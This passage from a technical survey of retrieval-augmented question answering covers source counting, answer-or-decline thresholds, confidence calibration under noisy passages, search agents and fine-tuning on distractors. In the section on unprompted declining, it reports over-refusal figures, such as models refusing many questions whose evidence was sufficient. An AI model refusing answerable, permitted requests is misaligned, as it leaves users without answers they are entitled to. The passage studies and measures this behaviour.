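The difference matters even if every origin is fairly reliable. Suppose an independent source gives the right year 70% of the time, only these two years are possible, and both were equally likely beforehand. If the five pages were independent, their 3 to 2 split would give 1931 a 70% chance of being right. Counting the three copies as one source lowers that chance to 30%. Giving each page its own agent, as MADAM-RAG does, wouldn't correct the error of counting the copies separately, because three of the five agents would start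 by defending 1931.

A system that counts by origin must identify which pages took the fact from the same place. Links, citations and news agency credits can show this directly. Nearly identical wording or a shared unusual mistake suggests copying, and publication dates help show which page came first. A paraphrase can hide the connection, so software that only removes duplicate text will miss some copies. The two pages that give 1932 need the same check, since they may also share a source. Builders should store each document's address, publisher, date and cited sources with every passage, because splitting a document often separates a fact from these details.

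Counting by origin still treats every origin as equally reliable, and reliability is hard to judge. When Liu, Ning and colleagues used a fixed rule to keep only results from trusted sources, GPT-4o-mini's F1 fell from 59.3 to 57.5 on conflicting questions and from 70.1 to 63.6 on the rest, possibly because the rule also removed useful evidence. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues describe a model that correctly answered that Singapore bans only the import and sale of chewing gum, then changed its answer because several seemingly authoritative pages said that chewing it was illegal.

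Neither kind of vote suits a question with several valid answers. When Wang and colleagues raised the number of documents supporting one of two correct answers from one to three, the score with an ordinary prompt fell by up to 8 points, which they attribute to models dropping the answer with less support. If the documents conflict because the answer has changed over time, one recent page can be right even when many older pages disagree with it. If the system can't establish where the information on the pages came from, it should give both answers and name the source of each.

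## Deciding whether to answer or decline

A system that cannot resolve a conflict between its sources can present both answers. If no answer is reliable enough, it can decline. Declining prevents some wrong answers but makes the system useless if it happens too often, so the choice depends on how likely an answer is to be right and how much harm a wrong one would do.

### When an answer is worth giving

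Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs c and declining earns 0. If the probability of being right is p, answering earns p − c(1 − p) on average. This is above zero when:

p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good (c = 1), the threshold is 0.5. With c = 3 it is 0.75, and with c = 19 it is 0.95.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) applies the same rule to a whole system. Writing τ for the threshold, its measure of usefulness is:

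utility = coverage × (accuracy among answered questions − τ)

Coverage is the share of questions the system answers. If 70% of its answers are right and the threshold is 0.75, utility is negative at any coverage above zero, so the system would do better to decline every question.

### Reading a coverage curve

A system can give each answer a confidence score and decline when the score is too low. Raising the cutoff lowers coverage (the share of questions answered) and should raise the accuracy of the remaining answers. A plot of accuracy against coverage shows whether it does. If accuracy hardly rises as coverage falls, the score does not separate right answers from wrong ones.

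*Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) compares two measures of confidence on a deliberately biased version of Natural Questions. With a cross-encoder's score, accuracy on the answered questions stayed flat as the system declined more of them, which fits the earlier finding that rerankers also rate distractors highly. With a model trained to judge the risk in the evidence, accuracy rose from 52.6% when the system answered everything to 62.0% when it declined the least confident 20%, and to 78.0% when it declined half.

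These averages hide how good the declined answers were. Per 100 questions, 52.6 answers are right at full coverage and 0.80 × 62.0 = 49.6 at 80% coverage, so only 3 of the 20 declined answers were right. The same subtraction gives the accuracy of each group:

| Questions, by confidence | Right answers per 100 questions | Accuracy within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident 50 | 39.0 | 78% |
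| Next 30 | 10.6 | 35% |
| Least confident 20 | 3.0 | 15% |

With c = 1, the threshold is 50%, so the system should decline the middle group of questions, which it answers correctly only 35% of the time. A team that looks only at average accuracy might answer them anyway and accept 80% coverage, because 62% of all the answers given are correct. The cutoff should instead depend on the accuracy of the answers just above it.

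Other error-coverage curves are less steep. In *Trust or Abstain?* (2026), raising the cutoff for answering from 0.05 to 0.30 lowered Llama-3.1-8B's coverage from 84.0% to 74.3% and its error rate among answered questions from 27.1% to 21.0%. About 26% of the answers this removed were right, so the higher cutoff is better only if c, the penalty for a wrong answer relative to the value of a right one, is above about 0.35.

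Any method looks more accurate if it answers fewer questions. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore compares methods at the same coverage, the share of questions answered, and *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports error rates at 80% and 90% coverage.

### Declining whenever evidence is missing

The simplest rule is to decline whenever the retrieved text is insufficient, which requires no confidence score. As shown earlier, models often answer correctly without sufficient context, so this rule discards some correct answers.

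In the earlier invented example of 200 questions, the rule would lose 20 right answers and prevent 35 wrong ones, which is a net gain if c is above 20/35, or about 0.57. The rule is therefore too strict for a low-stakes system. At higher stakes it is better than answering every question, but it still withholds answers that the model could reliably give without sufficient context, and it does not prevent the 16 wrong answers that came with sufficient context.

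A rule to decline every question whose gold passages are missing loses fewer right answers if the model already declines most of these questions. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) removed the gold passages for 400 questions from each of three datasets. With a combined word and embedding search, the system declined 76.7% of the time and gave wrong answers 12.8% of the time. The remaining responses, about 10%, were right answers that the rule would lose.

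### Combining confidence with sufficiency

Joren and colleagues use the sufficiency label as one of two signals:

1. **Get the model's rating of its own answer.** For an open model, they sample 20 answers to each question and ask the model five times whether the answer is correct. This gives a probability called P(True). For commercial models, where so many requests would cost too much, one prompt asks for the two most likely answers with a probability for each, and they keep the likelier one.
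2. **Label the context.** A smaller model, FLAMe, reads the retrieved text in pieces of 1,600 tokens. If it judges any piece sufficient, the label is 1, and otherwise it is 0.
3. **Fit a logistic regression.** On questions with known answers, this simple model learns how much weight each signal should have in predicting whether the answer is wrong.
4. **Set a threshold.** The system answers only if the combined score is high enough.

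In an invented example, the fitted formula for the probability of a right answer is σ(−3 + 5 × confidence + 1 × label), where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With c = 3, the system needs 0.75:

| Model's confidence | Context | Combined probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | Sufficient | 0.82 | Answer |
| 0.70 | Insufficient | 0.62 | Decline |
| 0.95 | Insufficient | 0.85 | Answer |

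The last row is a right answer that the blanket rule would probably have lost.

Adding the label improved accuracy on answered questions by 2–10% over using confidence alone. On HotpotQA, the gain was over 10% for Gemma 2 27B when it answered only the questions it was most confident about, and over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of questions.

On MuSiQue, the regression gave the label a weight of zero for Gemma. Gemma answered only 18.4% of those questions correctly and failed on most of them even when the context was sufficient, so the label did little to predict whether an answer would be right. FLAMe can also misjudge such questions, because when the evidence is spread over two pieces, each piece can look insufficient.

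The regression runs separately from the generator, so a team can change the threshold without changing the answers, which isn't possible when the model itself is trained to decline.

### Confidence when passages are noisy

The method depends on the model's confidence, which noise can distort. *NOVA* tested four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that stated their confidence as a percentage, and used two measures:

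- **Expected calibration error (ECE)** groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Answers given with 90% confidence that are right half the time have a gap of 0.4.
- **AUROC** is the probability that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. A coin toss would score 0.5.

With three passages from BM25 or Contriever, the average ECE was above 0.4 for every model, and the average AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.68. The researchers then added two noisy passages to a gold passage for two of the models. Irrelevant and related passages both raised average confidence, although neither kind contained useful information. Passages supporting a wrong answer damaged calibration most, because confidence stayed about the same while the answers became less reliable.

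The next table compares ways of obtaining a confidence score when the passages contain such noise. Each cell gives the average ECE, then the average AUROC:

| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt with rules about noise | P(True) | Trained with *NOVA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 / 0.61 | 0.31 / 0.67 | 0.48 / 0.43 | 0.27 / 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.37 / 0.73 | 0.32 / 0.70 | 0.43 / 0.56 | 0.26 / 0.77 |
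| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.41 / 0.66 | 0.37 / 0.62 | 0.46 / 0.59 | 0.31 / 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.44 / 0.65 | 0.39 / 0.57 | 0.39 / 0.57 | 0.34 / 0.72 |

The prompt told the models to ignore irrelevant passages and fall back on their own knowledge when passages conflicted or did not help. It lowered ECE for all four models, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy more closely on average. It also lowered AUROC for three of them, meaning their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

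For a system that declines, AUROC matters more than ECE. A team can correct a high ECE without changing the model by checking on labelled questions how often answers at each confidence level are right, but this doesn't help if right and wrong answers get the same scores. In *NOVA*, P(True), the signal that Joren and colleagues used for Gemma, did worse than chance for Llama. *NOVA* computed it from a single token's probability instead of repeated sampling, so the results may not carry over, but a team should test the signal under noise before relying on it.

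Larger models can have the same problem. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) altered questions and contexts from two datasets to introduce faults such as ambiguity, contradiction and missing facts. More than 73% of the responses from leading models had maximum confidence, but only 40–69% were right. A confidence threshold cannot separate right responses from wrong ones when both have the top score. These cases were unusually difficult, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better on ordinary questions.

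### How often models decline unprompted

Without a separate threshold, declining depends on the generator alone, and even recent models decline at widely different rates. Thakur and colleagues asked 700 questions that their *Minecraft* collection could answer and 300 that it could not. The last two columns apply the payoffs above to this mix of questions. They count half-right answers as half right and half wrong, and count any reply to an unanswerable question as wrong unless it acknowledges that the answer is missing.

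| Model, with five passages | Declined when unanswerable | Attempted when answerable | Accuracy on answerable questions | Score per 100 questions, c = 0.25 | Score per 100 questions, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.3% | 95.1% | 76.2% | 47.9 | −12.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 70.3% | 97.6% | 73.9% | 45.4 | −24.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, reasoning off | 36.0% | 99.0% | 77.2% | 45.4 | −49.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 87.7% | 78.7% | 56.8% | 35.0 | −17.3 |

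Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most cautious of the four models, comes last when the penalty for errors is low and second when it is high. With c = 3, all four score below zero, so a system that declined every question would beat them. With a penalty that high, a builder needs a further check on the model's answers.

How passages are retrieved also affects how often models decline to answer. Retrieving ten passages instead of five lowered the average decline rate on unanswerable questions, and adding both query rewriting and reranking lowered the rate for all 12 models tested. Better-matched passages probably make it harder for models to detect that a fact is missing. With retrieval, reasoning had no consistent effect on the decline rate. It lowered Gemma 4 31B's from 83.3% to 65.0% but raised Qwen3-8B's from 35.0% to 63.4%.

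Models also decline when they should answer. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 declined 25.9% of questions despite sufficient evidence, compared with 12.0% for Qwen3-235B. Muhamed and colleagues found that GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the single-document questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of the answerable ones. The best model refused for the right reason 73.0% of the time with one document and 47.4% with several. This is a strict measure, because a model that refuses for the wrong reason still avoids a wrong answer.

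Instructing a model to decline helps mainly when nothing in the prompt looks like an answer. According to *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) found that the instruction worked well for small models when evidence was missing, but not when the evidence was misleading.

Builders can test their own system with questions whose answers they know are not in the collection. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses 18 such questions and penalises every answer to them, even a correct one, because the model must have answered from memory. That scoring suits a system that must rely on its documents, but it would penalise useful answers from a trivia assistant.

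### Choosing between closed-book and retrieved answers

Before deciding whether to decline, a system can choose the better of two answers, one from the model's memory and one based on the passages. Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, tried to predict this choice for each question. They define the gain from retrieval as:

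gain = log [(quality with passages + ε) / (quality without passages + ε)]

The tiny constant ε avoids division by zero. A positive prediction selects the answer with passages, and any other prediction selects the closed-book answer.

Measures based on the question alone, such as how rare its words are, correlated with the true gain at about 0.1 or less, so a system can't use them to decide when to skip the search. The best predictor, a small trained model that used the question, the passages and both answers, reached correlations of 0.45 to 0.89, but it requires generating two answers to every question.

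A cheaper predictor, Internal Prober, reads the generator's internal state before it writes anything. It processes the question once alone and once with five passages, and estimates the quality of each answer. This avoids 82–95% of the token generation that the two-answer method needs. The table shows average scores from GPT-4o as judge, with Falcon-3-10B as the generator and BM25 as the retriever:

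| Question set | Never use passages | Always use passages | Internal Prober chooses | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 38.0 | 47.7 | 49.6–50.1 | 55.8 |
| HotpotQA | 31.7 | 52.5 | 52.8–53.0 | 58.7 |
| TriviaQA | 62.3 | 76.4 | 78.1–78.2 | 82.1 |

Internal Prober gained about 2 points on two datasets and almost nothing on HotpotQA. With E5, a stronger retriever, its gains on other measures of answer quality were usually smaller and sometimes disappeared. It also needs an open model and 24,000 training questions per dataset. With a good retriever, it is reasonable to use the retrieved answer by default.

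The prompt described earlier from Cao and colleagues, which gives the model its own closed-book draft along with the passages, needs no training but may limit the best achievable accuracy. Never losing a correct closed-book answer could add about 12 points for both Mistral-Large and o3-mini, but achieving the full gain would require always choosing correctly when to keep that answer.

A system that has estimated how likely its closed-book and passage-based answers are to be right can choose the likelier one and decline if its probability is below the threshold. If users need a source for every statement, the system can't use the closed-book answer and should decline when the passages don't support an answer.

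### A medical tool and a trivia assistant

The costs of a wrong answer can lead to opposite decisions with the same system. The next table applies three costs to the accuracy figures from *Beyond Semantic Relevance*. The values of c are illustrative, and scores are per 100 questions:

| Coverage | Right / wrong | Trivia assistant (c = 0.25, threshold 0.20) | Office help desk (c = 3, threshold 0.75) | Medical tool (c = 19, threshold 0.95) |
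|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52.6 / 47.4 | 40.8 | −89.6 | −848.0 |
| 80% | 49.6 / 30.4 | **42.0** | −41.6 | −528.0 |
| 50% | 39.0 / 11.0 | 36.3 | **6.0** | −170.0 |
| 0% | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The trivia assistant should answer 80% of questions, and the help desk should answer half. The medical tool should answer none unless it can identify a smaller group of questions that it answers correctly more than 95% of the time. Otherwise, it needs better retrieval or a better model before anyone uses it.

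Declining can also cause harm, for example by delaying treatment. If declining carries a penalty of d, the threshold falls to (c − d) / (1 + c). With c = 19 and d = 4, it is 0.75 instead of 0.95. If a tool passes the question to a clinician within minutes, d is small and the threshold should stay near 0.95.

A medical answer often contains several claims, and a system can decide separately whether to include each one. In *Claim-Selective Certification for High-Risk Medical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a simple threshold on the evidence for each claim covered 95.9% of the critical claims, but 4.9% of the claims it selected were unsupported. The full method lowered the unsupported share to 2.6% at the same coverage. The labels for supported claims were approximate, so these rates do not establish that the tool is safe for patients.

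A high threshold also takes more data to check. Even if a system makes no errors, it must answer at least 59 test questions before a team can be 95% confident that its accuracy is above 95%. The team should choose the threshold on one set of questions and check it on another. It should repeat the check after changing the retriever or the number of passages, because either change affects the noise in the prompt and therefore the model's confidence.

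## Searching again, and noise that builds up over repeated searches

When the first passages don't support an answer, a system can change the query and search again before declining to answer. The new search may find evidence the first one missed, but it also brings in new noise, and a misleading passage from the first search can shape the new query.

### Grading the results before answering

In corrective retrieval, a system searches, grades the passages, keeps or discards them, and then either answers or rewrites the query and searches again. Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, built an early version that searches at most twice. A small trained grader gives each of about ten passages a score between −1 and 1. Yalavarthi (2026), in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, gives the thresholds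 for PopQA as 0.59 and −0.99:

- If at least one passage scores above 0.59, the system keeps the results, splits them into strips of a few sentences and drops the strips that the grader rates as irrelevant.
- If every passage scores below −0.99, the system discards them all. ChatGPT rewrites the question as keywords for a web search, and the system filters the web pages in the same way.
- In all other cases, the system combines the filtered passages with filtered web results.

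This raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy on PopQA from 50.5% to 54.9%. Adding web results to ordinary RAG gave 52.2%, so extra information explains only part of the gain. Filtering the strips mattered more than discarding whole result lists. Accuracy fell to 49.8% without the filter, but it fell only 0.5 points when the system always combined both sources rather than discarding the first.

Yalavarthi reproduced the system with another small model, Phi-3-mini, and accuracy rose from 51.4% to 54.4%. The baseline used only the top passage, so some of that gain may come from reading more text. In nine cases that Yalavarthi examined, the grader responded mainly to matching names, so it would probably accept a distractor about the right person. On 40 questions about religion, the grader accepted the results more than half the time, yet the system answered only 5.0% correctly.

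A system can also grade the answer instead of the passages. *AB-RAG* (2026) uses a confidence estimate to decide whether to answer, retrieve more or decline. With a closed model on TriviaQA, 57.6% of the high-confidence answers and none of the 61 low-confidence ones were exactly right. But with a small Qwen model, almost every answer counted as high-confidence, so the system would rarely have searched again.

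### An agent that chooses its own queries

Many current systems, called search agents, leave these decisions to the generator, which writes a query, reads the results, and then either writes another query or answers. Each query and its results usually stay in the prompt, so noise from an early search is still there when the generator answers.

The search tool in *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) finds 300 candidate passages, reranks them and returns one short snippet from each of the best ten. The agent can request the text around a snippet, and the tool replaces repeated snippets with brief references.

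The danger is easiest to see in a question that takes two searches. This invented example asks who played the previous owner of the Millennium Falcon, before Han Solo, in *The Empire Strikes Back*:

| Step | With the right passage | With a distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Passage accepted after the first search | "Han Solo won the ship from Lando Calrissian in a card game." | "Chewbacca served for years as co-pilot of the Millennium Falcon." |
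| Second query | Who played Lando Calrissian in *The Empire Strikes Back*? | Who played Chewbacca in *The Empire Strikes Back*? |
| Answer | Billy Dee Williams | Peter Mayhew |

In the right-hand column, the second search returns a true passage that fully answers the second query, so a grader that compares the passage with that query will approve it. To catch the error, the system has to go back to the original question and check whether Chewbacca ever owned the ship.

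Real agents make similar errors. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, describe a question that asks for the state bird of a state identified by clues. One clue was that the state borders a region of a neighbouring country. GLM 5.1 inferred that the state could be outside the United States, settled on Uttarakhand in India, interpreted the other clues to fit, and incorrectly answered "Himalayan monal". Kimi K2.6 tested one candidate state after another and correctly reached Idaho and the mountain bluebird. The two agents used almost the same number of searches, 38 and 37.

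*K-BrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark of questions about Korea, found the same pattern. After an agent commits early to a candidate, its later searches tend to confirm that choice, and it treats unchecked clues as satisfied. In a case from *PRO-Step* (2026), a system pursued NBC instead of CBS at an intermediate step, ran the same useless search four times and then made up an answer. A version that checked each step detected the error and changed course.

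### Why five good steps can still fail

If each of five steps succeeds with probability 0.9, independently of the others, all five succeed 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. Checking and retrying change that figure. If p is the chance that a step succeeds at first, d the chance that a check catches a failure, and r the chance that a retry then works:

success per step = p + (1 − p) × d × r

Suppose the check catches half of the failures and never rejects a good result. If a retry is as likely to work as the first attempt (r = 0.9), each step succeeds 94.5% of the time and all five succeed 75% of the time. But a retry often fails for the same reason as the first attempt, for instance because the agent misreads the same clue again. With r = 0.3, all five steps succeed 64% of the time.

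Liu and Zhu found signs that when one attempt fails, later attempts are more likely to fail too. They ran six agents on BrowseComp-Plus and used human labels to track when each one found new evidence. Between 77.5% and 93.6% of search steps found none. When an agent found a document with the answer, it nearly always did so by the 25th step. Runs that ended in a wrong answer were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as successful ones, probably because an agent that can't find the answer keeps looking.

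### Tools on clean and noisy inputs

*Lost in the Noise* also used NoisyBench to test whether tools make a model more robust. Its researchers put reasoning models into a workflow with tools such as a retriever and a calculator. The workflow beat the plain models on clean inputs but did worse than them with each of the benchmark's three kinds of noise. The researchers propose three causes:

- The workflow encourages the model to trust tool outputs and other text in its context.
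- A partial conclusion based on noise returns in later steps.
- Noise leads the model to choose the wrong tools or call them repeatedly, which adds more irrelevant text.

The experiment is evidence for the reversal but not for any particular cause, because the researchers didn't test the three possible causes separately. They also don't specify whether the noise was in the original prompt or came back from the tools. If it was only in the prompt, the result is weak evidence about trust in tool outputs. Cao and colleagues found that Claude models were more robust when passages arrived as tool output, which is evidence against the first cause, at least for those models.

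There is better evidence for the second cause. Pagadala and colleagues also compared their four models' answers with and without the earlier wrong answer in the conversation. When the passages contained the right answer and the conversation confidently stated the wrong one, Nemotron's accuracy fell by 16.1 points, but the other three models lost at most 2.0. The earlier error was much more persistent when the passages were on topic but held no evidence, with 81.8% of definite answers across the four models repeating it. Most of these models could therefore abandon an early error if a later search found decisive evidence.

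### Changing only the retriever

To measure how much the search itself matters, a tester can keep the agent fixed and replace its retriever. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, built their benchmark for this purpose. It uses a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, including many chosen as distractors. Each search returned the first 512 tokens of five documents. The table shows accuracy and the average number of searches per question:

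| Agent | Accuracy with BM25 | Accuracy with Qwen3-Embed-8B | Searches with BM25 | Searches with Qwen3-Embed-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 23.2 | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 25.9 | 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 10.4 | 8.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The embedding retriever raised every agent's accuracy by 7 to 21 points and usually reduced the number of searches by one or two. GPT-4.1 reached 93.5% accuracy when given all the labelled evidence at once, so it could use the evidence but rarely found enough of it by searching.

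Embeddings aren't the better choice for every agent, however. Meng and colleagues, whose reranking tests used the same questions, found that BM25 did better than embeddings with gpt-oss-20b. This may be partly because their agent received passages. Chen and colleagues showed agents only the opening of each document, and documents in BrowseComp-Plus average more than 5,000 words, so BM25 could match words that the agent never saw.

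In a related 2026 test, Vuong and colleagues kept the agent, Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B, and the embedding index fixed, and changed what the search tool did with the results. Accuracy was 4.6% without search, 62.6% with embedding search alone, 70.8% with reranking and snippets, and 80.1% when the agent could also expand snippets and the tool removed repeats. They credit the gain from 62.6% to 70.8% to more relevant, compact snippets, but they added the reranker and the snippets together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

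They also compared three complete search systems with GPT-5.4 as the agent. All three used the same embedding index for each collection. The average number of searches is in brackets:

| Search system | BrowseComp-Plus, 100,000 documents | BrowseComp-Wikipedia, 6 million documents |
|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 84.7% (4.5) | 30.2% (9.1) |
| OpenResearcher | 91.4% (12.1) | 42.7% (30.9) |
| CORE | 94.9% (16.8) | 51.3% (41.7) |

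On BrowseComp-Plus, the most accurate system made the most searches. Each search with CORE returned about 3,400 tokens, compared with 26,300 for Tongyi DeepResearch, so the agent could search more often without filling its prompt.

The number of searches is therefore not a sign of quality in itself. When Liu and Zhu kept the retriever fixed and changed the agent, the most accurate agent, GLM 5.1, made a median of 14 searches per question and answered 74.1% correctly. The least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, made a median of 33 and answered 38.0% correctly. The difference came largely from whether the queries found the evidence.

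Returning more results per search didn't clearly help either. Pagadala and colleagues raised the number of results from 5 to 20 for two agents that had a wrong answer in their conversation. The share of answer-bearing documents the agents found rose by 8.6 points, but accuracy rose by 0.5 points (95% confidence interval −5.0 to 6.0).

### Keeping only exact spans

Text that an agent doesn't need takes up space at every later step. In Liu and Zhu's test, search snippets filled 66% to 85% of the prompt by the end. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch-Slice*, remove most of the text from fetched pages before the model reasons about it:

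1. A trained component reads the pages and predicts where the useful text is, as a document number, a start position and an end position.
2. Ordinary code copies exactly those spans, so this step can't introduce invented text.
3. The generator receives the question and the copied spans.

Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy over six question sets rose from 19.1% to 33.0%. Training data came from two of the sets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, but the average gain on the other four was almost as large, at 12.9 points. The gains ranged from 3.2 points on 2WikiMQA to 22.8 on PopQA.

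However, the baseline is suspiciously weak. Qwen2.5-7B answered only 13.4% of Natural Questions correctly when given full documents, so part of the improvement may come from fixing a problem with long prompts or answer format. The main results also cover only the "clean retrieval" setting and compare the method with unfiltered text instead of another filter.

Lu and colleagues argue that their method should keep working however much noise there is. In their model, a generator can attend to only T of N segments, so its chance of using the right one is about T/N, which shrinks as N grows. The span selector finds the right segment with probability q, and helps if q > T/N. But they treat q as constant, and the selector has to read the same noisy pages, so q may also fall as N grows.

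Copying spans exactly prevents paraphrasing errors, but a copied span can still be a distractor or leave out the sentence that explains it. CORE lets an agent request the surrounding text to recover missing context.

### Does searching again repair more errors than it adds?

For hard questions whose evidence is in the collection, repeated searching corrects far more errors than it compounds. When Chen and colleagues searched once with each full question, the top five results from Qwen3-Embed-8B contained 14.5% of the evidence documents. GPT-5, writing its own queries for the same retriever, found 79.0% over an average of about 22 searches. Some runs certainly followed false leads, but the resulting losses must be far smaller than this gain.

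Searching helps much less when it finds little useful evidence. *NoteVQA* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-397B on 252 questions about images, many of which depended on Chinese online communities. Searching corrected 33 wrong answers but made 28 right answers wrong, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Only 0.12% of the web searches returned useful evidence, and the agent often used later searches to support an early wrong guess. The study compared searching with not searching at all, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the second and later searches.

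Ordinary questions probably fall between these extremes. One search is often enough for them, and the modest gains from Corrective RAG suggest that a second search helps in a minority of cases. A builder can check whether further searches help more than they harm by comparing the answer after the first search with the final one, and counting corrected answers separately from those that became wrong.

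A limit on searches may also preserve most right answers. Liu and Zhu estimate that stopping after 20 search steps would have kept at most 86% to 92% of each agent's right answers, assuming that an agent stopped early would still give the same answer. An agent that has found nothing new in several searches should drop its current candidate and reread the original question before it reaches the limit, because rewording the query is unlikely to help.

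## Training models on noisy passages

Fine-tuning changes how a model responds to its input by training it further on a few hundred to tens of thousands of examples, whereas most of the methods so far change the input itself. Most of the experiments below used open models, because fine-tuning requires access to a model's weights or a provider that offers it as a service.

### What a training example contains

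Each example has a question, a set of passages and a target, which is the response the model should learn to give. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce this loss:

loss = −Σ log P(aₜ | a₁ … aₜ₋₁, question, passages)

The sum runs over the tokens aₜ of the target, so the loss is small when the model gives the target a high probability. The formula does not distinguish an answer found in the passages from one recalled from memory. Which of the two the model learns to give depends on four choices:

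- **Share of examples with a gold passage.** If every example has one, the model can learn that the answer is always in the prompt.
- **Kind of distractor.** The other passages can be random, come from the retriever, or be the ones with the highest distracting effect.
- **Order.** Shuffling the passages keeps the model from learning to favour a position, as described earlier.
- **Target.** It can be a bare answer, a rationale that leads to the answer, or a refusal.

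The target matters most when no passage holds the answer. This invented example uses the question about who owned the Millennium Falcon before Han Solo:

| Kind of target | A passage names the previous owner | No passage does |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | "Lando Calrissian" | "Lando Calrissian" |
| Rationale | "Passage 3 states that Solo won the ship from Calrissian, so the answer is Lando Calrissian." | "No passage names the previous owner, but it was Lando Calrissian." |
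| Refusal when evidence is missing | "Lando Calrissian" | "I don't know" |

### Five early methods

Methods from 2023 and 2024 differ mainly in which of these choices they changed:

- **RetRobust** (2023), by Yoran and colleagues, mixes top-ranked, low-ranked and random passages. The target is the correct answer.
- **Self-RAG** (2023) trains the model to output special tokens that indicate whether to use a document.
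- **RAFT** (2024) varies the proportion of distracting documents.
- **RAAT** (2024) concentrates on whichever noise the model currently handles worst.
- **InstructRAG** (2024) has the model write rationales that explain how the correct answer follows from the noisy documents, then trains it on them.

RAAT also changes the loss. At each step, the model processes one gold context and three noisy ones for the same question. Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Robust RAG*, give the loss as:

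loss = L_max + w × (L_max − L_min)²

L_max and L_min are the highest and lowest losses among the contexts, and w is a weight. Suppose the four losses are 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0, and w is 0.5. The total is 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.8² = 1.32. If training reduces the highest loss from 1.0 to 0.6, the total falls to 0.68. Reducing only the lowest loss raises the total, because it widens the gap between the highest and lowest losses.

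### Training on the hardest distractors

Amiraz and colleagues tested whether more distracting passages make better training data. They took 800 questions from Natural Questions and built three training sets from them, with five passages per question:

- **Retrieved:** the top five passages from an embedding retriever.
- **Reranked:** the top five after reranking.
- **Hard:** for half of the examples, one relevant passage and the four most distracting passages they could find or generate. For the other half, the five most distracting passages and no relevant one.

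They shuffled the passages and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B on each set. The test questions came from the rest of Natural Questions and from three datasets not used in training. Each test set contained equal parts of the three kinds of prompt. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, first without a relevant passage in the prompt, then with one, then overall:

| Training set | Natural Questions | PopQA | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
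|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 / 56.7 / 40.3 | 8.7 / 61.3 / 39.3 | 39.8 / 86.4 / 73.5 | 19.0 / 53.8 / 40.6 |
| Retrieved | 21.0 / 62.4 / 46.9 | 16.6 / 73.2 / 49.5 | 56.8 / 87.1 / 78.7 | 28.4 / 59.9 / 48.0 |
| Reranked | 19.9 / 63.2 / 47.0 | 18.0 / 75.1 / 51.2 | 58.4 / 87.5 / 79.4 | 30.4 / 59.6 / 48.6 |
| Hard | 32.0 / 59.8 / 49.4 | 21.6 / 71.2 / 50.4 | 68.9 / 87.0 / 82.0 | 36.8 / 59.7 / 51.0 |

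On Natural Questions, training on hard distractors instead of reranked passages raised accuracy by 12.1 points when no passage was relevant and lowered it by 3.4 points when one was. The averages imply that about 37% of these test prompts had no relevant passage, partly because half of the hard prompts lacked one by design. If the share were below about 22%, the model trained on reranked passages would score higher (0.22 × 12.1 ≈ 0.78 × 3.4), so a team with a good retriever could lose accuracy by training on hard distractors.

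Hard training helped the smaller model more clearly, raising the overall accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B by 2.1 to 7.6 points over the best alternative on each dataset. When no passage was relevant, this model did slightly worse on three of the four datasets after training on reranked passages than with no training.

The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the distractors themselves. The hard set also fixed the share of examples without a relevant passage at half, whereas in the other two sets that share depended on the retriever. Training on ordinary search results with the share also fixed at half would separate the two effects.

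### Recalling an answer or admitting ignorance

In the hard set, the target is the correct answer even when no passage supports it. The model can then produce the target only from memory, so the training teaches it to rely on memory instead of the passages. The results on TriviaQA fit this explanation. Training on 800 questions from another dataset could hardly have taught the model the TriviaQA answers, so it must already have had many of them in memory and failed to use them when distractors were present.

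This is the opposite of training a model to decline to answer, so the model guesses when it lacks the answer. Amiraz and colleagues measured only accuracy, which counts wrong answers and refusals the same way, so their results can't show whether wrong answers became more common.

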